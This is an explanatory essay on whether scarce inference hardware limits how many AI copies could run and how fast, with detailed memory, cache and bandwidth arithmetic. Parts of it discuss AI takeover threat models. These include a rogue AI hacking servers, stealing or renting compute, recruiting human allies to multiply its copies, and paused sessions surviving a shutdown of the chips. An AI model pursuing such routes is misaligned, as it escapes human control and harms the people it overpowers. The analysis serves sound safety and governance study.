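# Inference compute scarcity as a limit on the number and speed of AI copies

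## The argument from numbers and what it assumes about hardware

Inference means running a trained AI model, as distinct from training it, and inference compute is the hardware capacity this uses. Each chatbot reply uses some, as does each step taken by an AI agent (a model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools). The supply is limited because advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories and need scarce memory and a great deal of power.

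Some arguments that AI could overpower humanity rely on the claim that once a capable model exists, its developer could run millions of copies at once, and that the copies might think much faster than people. A copy here means one continuously running session of a model, with its own task and its own record of the text it has read. Critics reply that chips are scarce, so the copies would be few or slow. Much of the disagreement depends on arithmetic, though some of the inputs are very uncertain.

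### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that the danger of an AI takeover does not depend on a system far cleverer than any person. Many accounts of a takeover involve such a system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described machines with "cognitive superpowers" in fields such as hacking, persuasion and weapons research. Karnofsky instead supposed a system that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He left aside why such a system would turn on people and asked only whether it could win if it did.

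Karnofsky's next premise is that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has just trained the first human-level system has the hardware to run a great many copies of it. He estimated that there could be several hundred million copies running for about a year each, based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which tries to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He called this only a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on the chips they had, so the population might soon reach billions. He thought a group of that size, with skills like those of highly paid scientists and engineers,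 could win if it coordinated against humanity.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, adds speed to the argument from numbers. He first published his description of "powerful AI" in 2024 and repeats it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it can run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He tied the "millions" to the computing clusters he expected by about 2027, and allowed that the physical world or slow software might hold the copies back. Later in the essay, he asks the reader to imagine a national security adviser assessing 50 million such geniuses, who take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes.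 The 50 million is assumed for the thought experiment, so it shouldn't count as an estimate of what any cluster could run.

Both men estimate the number of copies from the training cluster. They assume that running a copy takes little compute compared with training the model, and that the owner can switch the cluster from training to running copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post that also expects millions of concurrent instances, uses the common term for this situation. A compute overhang exists when the hardware to run many powerful systems is in place before the software is developed. Amodei also assumes that the same chips can supply both the number of copies and their speed at the same time.

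### The objection from scarce chips

The computer scientist Boaz Barak stated the objection plainly in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022). Models at the time needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters, he wrote, and later ones would need more, although people often assume that they can clone an AI as many times as they like because it exists in the virtual world. He estimated that simulating one person with a model of X trillion parameters would cost between $10X and $100X an hour, or $100 to $1,000 an hour at 10 trillion parameters. Few employers would replace a person with a copy at that price. Barak described the calculation as a post-it stuck to the back of an envelope, and it used 2022 chips and prices.

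The philosopher Toby Ord gave a later version in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, give better answers when they use more computing on a task. Ord calculated that if developers reach a new level of ability by using 100 times more computing per task, the chips that trained the model can serve only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready. The first human-level systems might cost more than the equivalent human labour. Karnofsky's snowball, in which copies earn money to rent chips for more copies, cannot start while every copy runs at a loss. Ord saw a benefit in this because researchers could study such systems and show them to world leaders before the systems changed society.

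GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise lists fewer simultaneous copies among the consequences. Ord's conclusion, however, depends on the extra computing going into deployment. He found the effects much harder to predict if developers use it for training instead.

Casey Milkweed's *Compute as People* measures the scarcity in terms of labour. It estimates that one Nvidia H100 AI chip takes half an hour to do about an hour of expert human work, on tasks that models can already do. Nvidia's installed hardware at the end of 2024 amounted to about 4 million H100s. Running constantly, it could do as much work as 8 million people working at once, a little under 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. Because chips can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, this is equivalent to some 34 million employees, or about 3%.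 Milkweed did not expect the shortage to last. If the cost of inference kept falling tenfold a year, the same calculation would give 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027.

BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs* shows most clearly how much depends on the number of copies. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. The essay argues that if AGI is expensive to run and only a few copies exist, the world just after its arrival would be "virtually unchanged", but if it is cheap, there might be hundreds of millions of copies. That contrast seems right for the economy but is less reliable for takeover, because some routes to power need very few copies.

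### What a copy uses

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Barak counts 200 tokens as 150 words. A model ordinarily writes one token at a time, and for each token it runs a calculation over its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A copy can run only if the weights are in chip memory. Each chip has a fixed amount of memory, so a frontier model needs many chips linked together, as an essay on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital explains.

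This memory is mostly high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits right beside the processor. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* says an H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which the chip can read at 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, one full read of the memory takes about 0.024 seconds. If a model's weights filled the memory and each new token required all of them, a single copy could write at most about 42 tokens per second, however fast the processor. Many current models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only part of the weights for any one token (the active parameters), so they have less to read and can go faster.

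Reading all those weights to produce one token for one copy is wasteful, so operators use batching. The chip fetches a portion of the weights once and applies it to the next token of many sessions, perhaps dozens, before fetching the next portion. The extra sessions add little time until the processor itself becomes the bottleneck. This weakens Barak's point about storage, because although running the model at all requires dozens of chips to hold its weights, many copies can share those chips.

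Each copy of a model needs its own context cache (also called the KV cache), except for text it has in common with other copies. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to process all of it again for every new token. Agents' caches are large. For example, the coding sessions replayed in *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, grow beyond 100,000 tokens. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, came from cached prompts. Reusing the cache saves a great deal of processing, but the cache still occupies memory. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, a system can run out of memory capacity while it still has spare processing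 power and memory bandwidth.

An operator must therefore choose, for each chip, between a small batch of fast copies and a large batch of slower ones. Copies in a large batch run more slowly because every step involves reading more caches and doing more calculation. Artificial Analysis plots this tradeoff as concurrent agents per megawatt against speed. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes the rate at which each agent receives tokens from the total output of each chip.

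Because chips differ, analysts need a common unit. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counts capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given stock of hardware. The unit is convenient, but two chips with the same processing power can still differ in memory, and memory often determines how many copies fit.

### Number, speed and total work

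"Chips are finite" can mean that few copies run at once, that each copy runs slowly, or that all the copies together get through only so much work. People on both sides slide from one of these to another. Two short formulas keep them apart:

N = H × s × n(v)

W = N × v / t

- N is the number of copies running at the same time.
- H is the number of AI chips in the world, in H100-equivalents.
- s is the share of those chips available to the system in question.
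- v is the speed of one copy, in tokens per second.
- n(v) is how many copies one chip can support at that speed.
- W is the number of worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the output of one full-time human worker on tasks the model can do.
- t is the number of tokens per second that matches one working person.

Some invented figures illustrate the formulas. Suppose there are 10 million H100-equivalents and one system runs on a tenth of them. If each chip supports five copies, each generating 50 tokens per second, the system has 5 million copies. If 10 tokens per second match one person, those copies amount to 25 million worker-equivalents. Suppose the operator then doubles the speed of each copy, and only two copies fit on each chip at that speed. The number of copies falls by 60%, to 2 million, but total work falls by only 20%, to 20 million worker-equivalents, so counting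 copies alone would overstate the loss.

Extra chips raise H and so raise the number of copies, N. They do much less for the speed of each copy, v, because a second cluster can run more copies but does not make the existing ones think faster. A task whose steps must be done in order therefore finishes no sooner.

Published estimates measure different things. A report by Jason Li, summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models, which is a figure for N. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates W by dividing the tokens that AIs process in a day by the tokens a human worker reads, thinks and writes. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, gives number, speed and share of computing together, which is rarer and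 more useful. In that scenario, a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing by the end of 2027. Counting only speed, those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

Estimates also differ on the share s. Karnofsky and Amodei base it on the cluster that trained the model. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *Counting AGIs* objected that this is relevant for at most a few months of containment, after which such systems would be running on most of the world's hardware.

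The least certain quantity is t. Barak started with speech, at 200 tokens a minute, or a little over 3 per second. After allowing for unspoken thought and repeated attempts at the same problem, he arrived at 100,000 to a million tokens an hour, or about 28 to 280 per second. The AI 2027 forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second, or around 13 tokens.

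This spread can affect an estimate more than everything else in it. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on the blog 01.me, put the world's supply at only 6.8 million "AI workers", but each of them writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens per second. Together they do the work of about 200 million people at Barak's rate for speech, or fewer than 3 million at the top of his range.

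If a model needs 100 times more tokens for the same task, t rises a hundredfold and W falls, but the chips can still hold roughly as many sessions as before (somewhat fewer if longer reasoning enlarges the caches). Ord's objection, which he put in terms of fewer simultaneous copies, is therefore about total work. It is a strong argument if the premise holds, but it does not show that someone trying to shut down every running session would have few to find.

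### How many is many

The yardsticks below are round numbers. The count of lab staff and the counts of knowledge workers depend heavily on whom one includes.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Staff of the frontier AI labs | 10,000 |
| Largest private employer (Walmart) | 2.1 million |
| Knowledge workers in the United States | 100 million |
| Knowledge workers worldwide (Milkweed's figure) | 1 billion |
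| World population | 8 billion |

Ord's hundredfold cut would reduce Karnofsky's several hundred million copies to the equivalent of several million, which is still more people than any company employs. The same cut would reduce Amodei's millions to tens of thousands, a tiny number compared with the world's office workers but several times the staff of the frontier labs.

How many AI copies would be dangerous depends on the route to power. To outnumber humanity, as in Karnofsky's main scenario, AI would need at least hundreds of millions of copies or worker-equivalents, so hardware limits are directly relevant. A system that aimed to take over AI research and build its own successors would be competing with thousands of people. Other routes hardly depend on numbers. Bostrom's scenario relies on the quality of one system's plans. Amodei separately lists the danger that terrorists might use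 some of the AI geniuses to cause far more destruction than they could alone, which might take only a few copies and a few willing people.

In an appendix, Karnofsky considered the case of few copies, imagining that people deliberately confine human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's hardware. A single AI could still break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money, and rent machines until those allies were running a huge number of copies. He called this world "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman.

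A few AI copies need very little hardware, but a large number need a lot, and it has to be hardware that somebody can rent or steal. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, so far more hardware exists than when Karnofsky wrote. However, paying customers are competing for it. In the kind of shortage that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* examines, access to frontier models becomes more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones. A rogue AI would have to outbid those customers to rent servers, though it could avoid this by stealing computing time, at least until the owners noticed.

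## How much hardware one copy needs

An AI that rented or stole servers would need enough memory for all of its weights to run one copy, but further copies on the same machine need memory only for their own context caches. The first copy of a large model can therefore take a whole server, while the hundredth takes a small fraction of one chip. Multiplying the first copy's hardware needs by the number of copies greatly overestimates the total, and counting only what the hundredth copy needs leaves out the memory for the weights.

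The memory budget fits in one formula:

N = (M − P × b) / (c × L)

- N is the number of copies that fit.
- M is the machine's total HBM.
- P is the number of parameters, and b is the bytes each one takes.
- c is the bytes of cache per token of context.
- L is the number of tokens each copy holds that it doesn't share with others.

This limit on the number of copies is based on memory alone, and running them at a useful speed lowers it further.

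### Weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its model designs in enough detail to fill in every term. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up about 800 GB. The real total is somewhat higher because only the "experts", which hold nearly all of the parameters, use 4 bits. At 16 bits, the model would need 3.2 TB. Using fewer bits can make the model somewhat less capable, which a later section covers.

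V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers use six of 384 experts for each token, so only 49 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, are active at a time. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may require different experts and all of them have to be ready. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a newer DeepSeek model that partly avoids this problem by keeping 196 billion parameters in lookup tables. The text itself determines which entries the model will need, so the server can fetch them from its ordinary memory in advance.

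Suppose V4 Pro runs on a GB300 rack, which links 72 Nvidia chips. Each chip has 288 GB of HBM, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, so the rack has about 20.7 TB. The weights take 4% of that, leaving 19.9 TB.

### How the cache grows

In an ordinary language model, every layer stores two lists of numbers (a "key" and a "value") for each token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These stored lists, called the key-value cache, take up memory in proportion to the length of the text. The memory per token depends on the number of layers, the length of the lists and the bits per number.

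*DeepSeek-V4* uses a common design as its baseline, in which each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, stored at 16 bits per number. That comes to 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, or about 250 kilobytes per token in a model with V4 Pro's 61 layers. A copy with a million tokens of context would need about 250 GB for keys and values, nearly all of a GB300 chip's memory.

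V4 Pro needs about a fiftieth of this. It stores one list that serves as both key and value, and it merges neighbouring tokens into a single entry. The team behind vLLM, open-source software for running models, counts 30 layers that merge about four tokens into one entry and 31 that merge 128. Each entry has 512 numbers, most of them at 8 bits, and takes 576 bytes. The lightly compressed layers also keep a 64-byte index key per entry, which helps the model find the relevant parts of a long text. The total per token is:

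- lightly compressed layers: 30 × (576 + 64) / 4 = 4,800 bytes
- heavily compressed layers: 31 × 576 / 128 ≈ 140 bytes
- together: about 4.9 kilobytes

Each copy also keeps its latest 128 tokens uncompressed, but this adds only a few megabytes. The calculation above agrees closely with vLLM's, which gives 9.62 GiB for a context of just over a million tokens at 16 bits per number, and roughly half that in the format vLLM uses.

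Reducing how much of its cache a model reads doesn't necessarily reduce how much it stores. The cloud company Together AI points out that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, read only selected parts of the cache for each new token but still had to keep the whole cache in memory. This saved work but didn't make room for more copies. V4 Pro's merging does make room, and its cache at a million tokens is a tenth the size of V3.2's.

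The table applies the budget to the rack. The three context lengths correspond to roughly 22,000, 100,000 and 750,000 words.

| Context per copy | V4 Pro cache per copy | Copies that fit, on paper | Copies at the density measured on B300 chips | Copies with the common cache design, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens | 0.15 GB | 135,000 | 13,000 | 2,700 |
| 130,000 tokens | 0.64 GB | 31,000 | 3,000 | 610 |
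| 1 million tokens | 4.9 GB | 4,000 | 390 | 80 |

### What real servers hold

The "measured" column is about ten times lower than the paper one. It is based on a test in which *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on V4 Pro, using an eight-chip B300 server, and found room for about 43 million tokens of cache in the server's HBM. The budget formula gives about 300 million tokens for that server, seven times as many. The table's figure is the measured 5.4 million tokens per chip multiplied by 72. This somewhat underestimates the rack's capacity, because the weights take up a much smaller share of memory in the rack than in a single server.

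Some of the sevenfold gap has known causes. The chips need working space for calculations, and in the set-up vLLM recommends, each chip also keeps its own copy of the non-expert weights. The serving software saves uncompressed snapshots of the latest 128 tokens at several points in a session so it can resume from them, and these took up nearly half of the long-term cache storage in DeepSeek's own V4 service. Padding also wastes some memory, and a later vLLM layout recovered about 10%. These causes don't obviously add up to a factor of seven, so better software may close part of the gap. Until then, the paper column is too optimistic for planning.

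The formula is much better at comparing machines. An eight-chip B200 server has two-thirds of the memory of the B300 server, but the weights take the same 800 GB on both, so by the formula it has only half the room for caches. Quilici and colleagues measured 22 million tokens on the B200s, almost exactly half the B300 figure.

A full rack may also hold several sets of the weights. Operators often use some chips to read prompts and others to write replies, and each group needs its own set. One of SemiAnalysis' GB300 configurations has three groups of eight chips for reading and one group of 16 for writing. A rack has room for the four sets of weights, which take 3.2 TB, but the memory on the reading chips isn't available for the caches of copies that are writing.

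### Sharing text between copies

Copies that start from the same text can share its cache. Suppose every copy on the rack has 130,000 tokens of context, and the first 100,000 are identical, perhaps instructions and a large body of code. The rack stores that part once, in about half a gigabyte, and each copy adds only 30,000 tokens of its own. In theory, the number of copies that fit rises from 31,000 to about 135,000.

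The shared text has to come at the beginning, because the stored numbers for each token depend on everything before it. Two copies that read the same book after different instructions need separate caches for the book. Thousands of copies with the same briefing therefore take little memory to hold at first, but they need more as each builds up its own history.

Many coding agents already hand parts of a task to "subagents", which are further sessions of the same model. Some subagents branch off from the parent's context and reuse its cache. Others start fresh, and SemiAnalysis notes that the system then has to process their first request in full. A fresh subagent usually has less text to store, though, so it takes less memory than its parent.

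Operators can also limit L directly. When an agent's context is nearly full, its software can replace the history with a summary. This frees memory, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

### Why memory runs short for agents

An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, with the latest tool result added at the end. In AgentX, the benchmark used in Quilici and colleagues' tests, the median session has 43 turns, according to vLLM. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, and the system has already processed more than 96% of the input.

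The typical request adds fewer than 6,000 new tokens, while a V4 Pro copy's cache takes up 0.7 GB of memory. Deleting the cache between steps would free that memory, but the chips would then have to process all 142,000 tokens again, about 25 times as many. Keeping the cache is usually better, so the copy occupies memory even while it waits for a test to run or a web page to load and needs no processing.

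AgentX began with 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis' own staff using the coding tool Claude Code. That is a narrow sample, but other figures support the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware reported that cached prompts supply over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, and it also cites a call-centre consultancy where rereading old conversation made up 96% of agents' input. The OpenRouter figure comes from one platform and was made public by Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenRouter investor. OpenRouter also has to guess which traffic comes from agents, using signs such as how often they call tools. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

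Hardware comparisons also suggest that memory can limit throughput. GB300 chips have 50% more HBM than the earlier GB200 chips. SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack running V4 Pro could deliver up to 2.83 times the throughput of a GB200 rack. It attributes the gain to the extra memory, which allowed an arrangement that didn't fit on the older rack. The test used requests of only 8,000 tokens, much shorter than an agent's.

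### Moving caches to slower memory

Servers can also keep a cache in ordinary memory (DRAM) or on solid-state disks, which are slower than HBM but much cheaper per gigabyte. A copy that is writing needs its cache in HBM because it reads the cache for every token. While a copy waits for a tool, the operator can move its cache to DRAM or disk, then return it to HBM when the result arrives.

This is called offloading, and it increases the number of sessions that can stay open much more than the number that can generate text at once. DeepSeek keeps the main part of its caches on disk for at least 72 hours. At V4 Pro's cache size per token, a 10 TB disk could hold the main caches of about 15,000 paused sessions of 130,000 tokens each. Any of these sessions could resume without rereading its history. Switching off a server's chips would stop its running copies but leave the caches on disk intact.

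The main drawback of keeping caches in DRAM rather than HBM is delay. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on the B300 server, and caches in HBM supplied 91% of the input text. On the B200 server, HBM supplied only 73% and DRAM nearly 20%, even with just 196 sessions. On older H200 chips, which have less HBM, relying on DRAM made delays unreasonable as the number of users grew.

Offloading also uses other resources. Systems typically write everything in the HBM cache to DRAM too, so Quilici and colleagues found that offloading works best with 1.5 to 3 times as much DRAM as HBM cache. An offloaded cache must be loaded back into HBM before its copy can use it, which leaves less space for other caches. This is why the vLLM team found that returning each session to its previous chip worked better than spreading the load evenly.

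Operators can save storage by recomputing part of a cache when they need it, but this uses more compute. Rebuilding V4 Pro's uncompressed recent entries exactly means processing about 7,800 tokens again, because each of the 61 layers depends on 128 tokens in the layer below. DeepSeek found that this took too much compute in its live service. For V4.1-Flash, it reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and accepts a slightly inaccurate result, which it says has a negligible effect on quality.

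### The smallest machine that will do

V4 Pro can run on a single server with eight B200 or B300 chips, according to vLLM. On H100s, which have 80 GB each, the weights alone would fill ten chips, so the model would need two eight-chip servers. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too big for one B200 server. At 4 bits, its weights would take 1.4 TB of the server's 1.5 TB, leaving almost no room for anything else. vLLM ran it on 16 GB300 chips. Smaller models need much less hardware. For example, vLLM ran the 428-billion-parameter MiniMax M3 on two B300s.

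A machine that can run one copy of V4 Pro can usually run many. At the measured density, the eight-chip B300 server has room for about 1,400 copies with 30,000 tokens of context each, 330 with 130,000, or 43 with a million. If it runs only one copy with 130,000 tokens, that copy's cache takes up less than 0.1% of the memory. The processors are also mostly idle, because there are no other copies to batch with it.

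vLLM puts the full cost of owning and running 12 GB300 chips at about $28 an hour. At that rate, a copy with an eight-chip server to itself costs about $18 an hour. When 256 sessions share the 12 chips, each costs about 11 cents an hour, less than a hundredth as much. Barak's 2022 formula gives $16 to $160 an hour for a model of this size, so even his lowest estimate is close to the cost of a copy with its own server. However, an hour of a session isn't the same as an hour of a person's work, and the number of tokens a task takes could cancel much of the saving from sharing.

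A rogue AI of V4 Pro's size would need a complete modern server, or several older ones with fast links between them, before its first copy could run at a normal speed. The same hardware would have room for tens or hundreds more copies. Securing individual large servers therefore matters more than the total number of chips might suggest, at least for models that can't be shrunk to fit smaller machines.

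### What outsiders don't know

These estimates rely on open models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which they place "in the same range", but that is an outside estimate.

The number of parameters has its largest effect on the minimum hardware needed to run a model. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits would take 5 TB, so it would need at least 18 GB300 chips just for its weights, which is more than a single server has. On a full rack, the larger weights would leave 15.7 TB for caches instead of 19.9 TB. If each copy's cache stayed the same size, the number of copies would fall by only about 21%.

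The size of the cache is a much bigger unknown. At 130,000 tokens per copy, the same rack can hold 610 copies with the common design or 31,000 with V4 Pro's, a fiftyfold difference. V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes per token, less than a fifth of V4 Pro's figure. Only four of its 40 layers store their own long-range cache, which the others reuse, and most of the numbers take 4 bits. It's a smaller model, and DeepSeek says it trails the largest ones on science tasks that need expert knowledge, so we can't assume that a frontier model could use the same design without loss. Still, if the leading labs have made similar savings, they could hold many times more copies than the common design would allow. To estimate how many, it would be more useful to know the cache size per token than the number of parameters.

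## How fast one copy can think

A server with enough memory for hundreds of copies may still run them too slowly to be useful. Each copy has to fetch billions of numbers from memory for every token it writes, and the time this takes limits its speed.

### One token at a time

When a model reads a prompt, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens together. The model has to write one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Engineers call reading "prefill" and writing "decode". Reasoning models think during decode, by writing long passages before they answer.

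The processor has too little storage of its own to hold the active weights and the copy's cache, so it fetches them from HBM again for every token. Fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) call decode "memory bound" for this reason in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. They add that arithmetic on Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that memory matters more than arithmetic.

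The ceiling follows directly:

v ≤ B / (W + K)

- v is the speed of one copy, in tokens per second.
- B is the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.
- W is the size of the active weights, in bytes.
- K is the part of the copy's cache that the model reads for each token, in bytes.

A "dense" model uses all of its weights for every token. With 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, the weights take up 70 GB. An H100 has an advertised memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, so one copy running on it can write at most 48 tokens per second, even with an empty cache. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that real chips sustain about three-quarters of their advertised bandwidth, which would lower the limit to 36. Storing the weights at 4 bits would double the limit.

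DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits each, a copy must read only about 25 GB per token, roughly a third of the dense model's 70 GB. A context of 130,000 tokens adds at most 0.64 GB. With the common cache design, the same context would add more than 30 GB and cut the copy's speed by more than half.

### More chips help only up to a point

If a model's weights are split evenly across ten chips, all ten can read their parts at the same time, with ten times the memory bandwidth of one chip. However, the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each time the next step can't start until they finish. Each exchange takes only microseconds, but a large model needs hundreds per token.

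Erdil's paper, which he wrote at Epoch AI, includes a simple formula for this:

time per token = W / (n × B) + 2 × t × r × ℓ × (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of chips, ℓ the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, and t the time a message takes to pass from one chip to the next. The square root appears because engineers can divide the weights so that each exchange involves only about √n chips. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, a dense 80-layer model from Meta, at 16 bits on H100s. Erdil assumes that r is 4 and t is one microsecond.

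| Chips | Time reading weights | Time communicating | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 160 |

Running the copy on more than 26 chips makes it slower, so a developer with a million H100s can't make one copy of this model think any faster than a developer with a few dozen.

Erdil's full model also includes other delays, such as the time it takes to start each operation. It gives a top speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 on 14 H100s, and 122 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 48 H100s. Both figures include a boost from speculative decoding, a technique explained below.

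Epoch AI's paper summary, *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives two rules of thumb. A dense model's top speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Top speed also rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson list Nvidia's Rubin chip with eight stacks of HBM4 memory, each delivering up to 2,048 GB per second. The total is almost five times the H100's bandwidth, but by the cube-root rule it would raise top speed by only about 70%. Extra bandwidth helps more at lower speeds, where reading from memory takes up most of the time.

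Network latency matters more than bandwidth because the messages are small. Ma and Patterson recommend networks with fewer hops between chips, and switches that combine results passing through them. Erdil assumes a hop time for H100-generation hardware, so the 26-chip optimum could shift as networks improve.

### The price of speed

The fastest setups give all their chips to one copy, so they lose the efficiency of batching. In Erdil's simplest case, with a dense 16-bit model and short texts, an H100 can serve up to about 300 copies at once without slowing any of them down, because the arithmetic takes no longer than reading the model's weights from memory.

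With agents' long contexts, though, reading the caches also takes time, so with b copies in the batch the ceiling becomes:

v ≤ n × B / (W + b × K)

Suppose the 70 GB dense model, which has 80 layers and the common cache design, runs on a server with eight H100s. Each copy has 27,000 tokens of context, which take up nearly 9 GB of cache.

| Copies | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
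|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 GB | 340 | 340 |
| 8 | 141 GB | 190 | 1,520 |
| 64 | 636 GB | 42 | 2,700 |

With 64 copies the memory is full, and the chips read all of it at every step. Each copy then runs at one-eighth the speed of a single copy running alone, but the server's total output is eight times higher. The table leaves out communication, which would slow the single copy the most.

In mixture-of-experts models, batching also increases the amount of weight data read at each step, because different copies need different experts. A single copy of V4 Pro reads 3% of the weights per token. If experts are chosen at random, ten copies use about 15% of them at each step, 64 copies use nearly two-thirds, and 256 copies use 98%. A batch of 256 therefore reads about 32 times as much weight data per step as a single copy, but only an eighth as much per token.

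Erdil's figures for DeepSeek-V3 show how steep the tradeoff can be. At 215 tokens per second, 14 chips serve one copy. At 116 tokens per second, which he considers a more economical choice, 54 chips serve 247 copies. Each chip therefore serves 64 times as many copies at a little over half the speed.

These calculations assume ideal conditions, but measurements also show diminishing returns from extra copies. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests of medical language models on Nvidia A800 chips, in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut costs 2.6-fold. If cost is proportional to hardware time, total output rose 2.6-fold and each request ran at a little under half its former speed.

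### A test with real coding sessions

AA-AgentPerf, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, measures this tradeoff directly. It replays sessions of up to 200 turns in which AI agents fixed problems in public code repositories. The average request has about 27,000 tokens of input. The benchmark simulates each tool call by pausing for about as long as the real tool would take, typically one second.

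Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) set targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for V4 Pro. Three-quarters of the requests had to reach the target speed. The test also limited the wait for the first token, from 10 seconds at the slowest target to 3 seconds at the fastest. For each target, the software kept doubling the number of agents until the system failed, then searched for the largest number that passed.

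A technical post from Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 rack and 1.4 on the older H200, both at the slowest speed target. Sources disagree on what that target was. The post lists the targets as 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis lists them as 20, 60 and 180, and another Nvidia post about the same results uses 20 and 60. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) also places the 57.5 figure at 20 tokens per second. An AI-generated summary above Nvidia's technical post attributes the GB300's advantage to the fastest target, which contradicts the post's own table.

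The 41-fold gap between the chips partly reflects who configured them. Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 one and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The gap per megawatt is smaller, at about 24-fold, because a GB300 uses more power. The per-megawatt figure includes only the power used by the chips and their memory, not cooling or networking.

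Fast links between chips account for much of the GB300's lead. Vaughan lists 61,354 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack and 21,053 for a single server of B300s, a closely related chip. Nvidia submitted both configurations, so a difference in effort between submitters can't explain the threefold gap.

At 57.5 agents per chip, a rack of 72 chips runs about 4,100 copies. At the memory density measured in the previous section, the same rack can hold around 13,000 copies with 30,000 tokens each. The two figures come from different tests with different software, but they suggest that meeting even the slowest speed target cuts the number of copies to about a third of what fits in memory.

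According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the benchmark's results for each system are now a curve that plots total output against the speed of each request. The curve is more useful than the old speed targets for estimating numbers of copies, because an operator can pick any speed between those targets.

### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding gets around the limit on speed by producing more than one token each time the chips read the large model's weights. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once, much as it processes a prompt.

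The check compares the probabilities that the two models give each guessed token. It accepts the token if the large model's probability is at least as high as the small model's. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement token. The rule for drawing the replacement ensures that the text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so no quality is lost.

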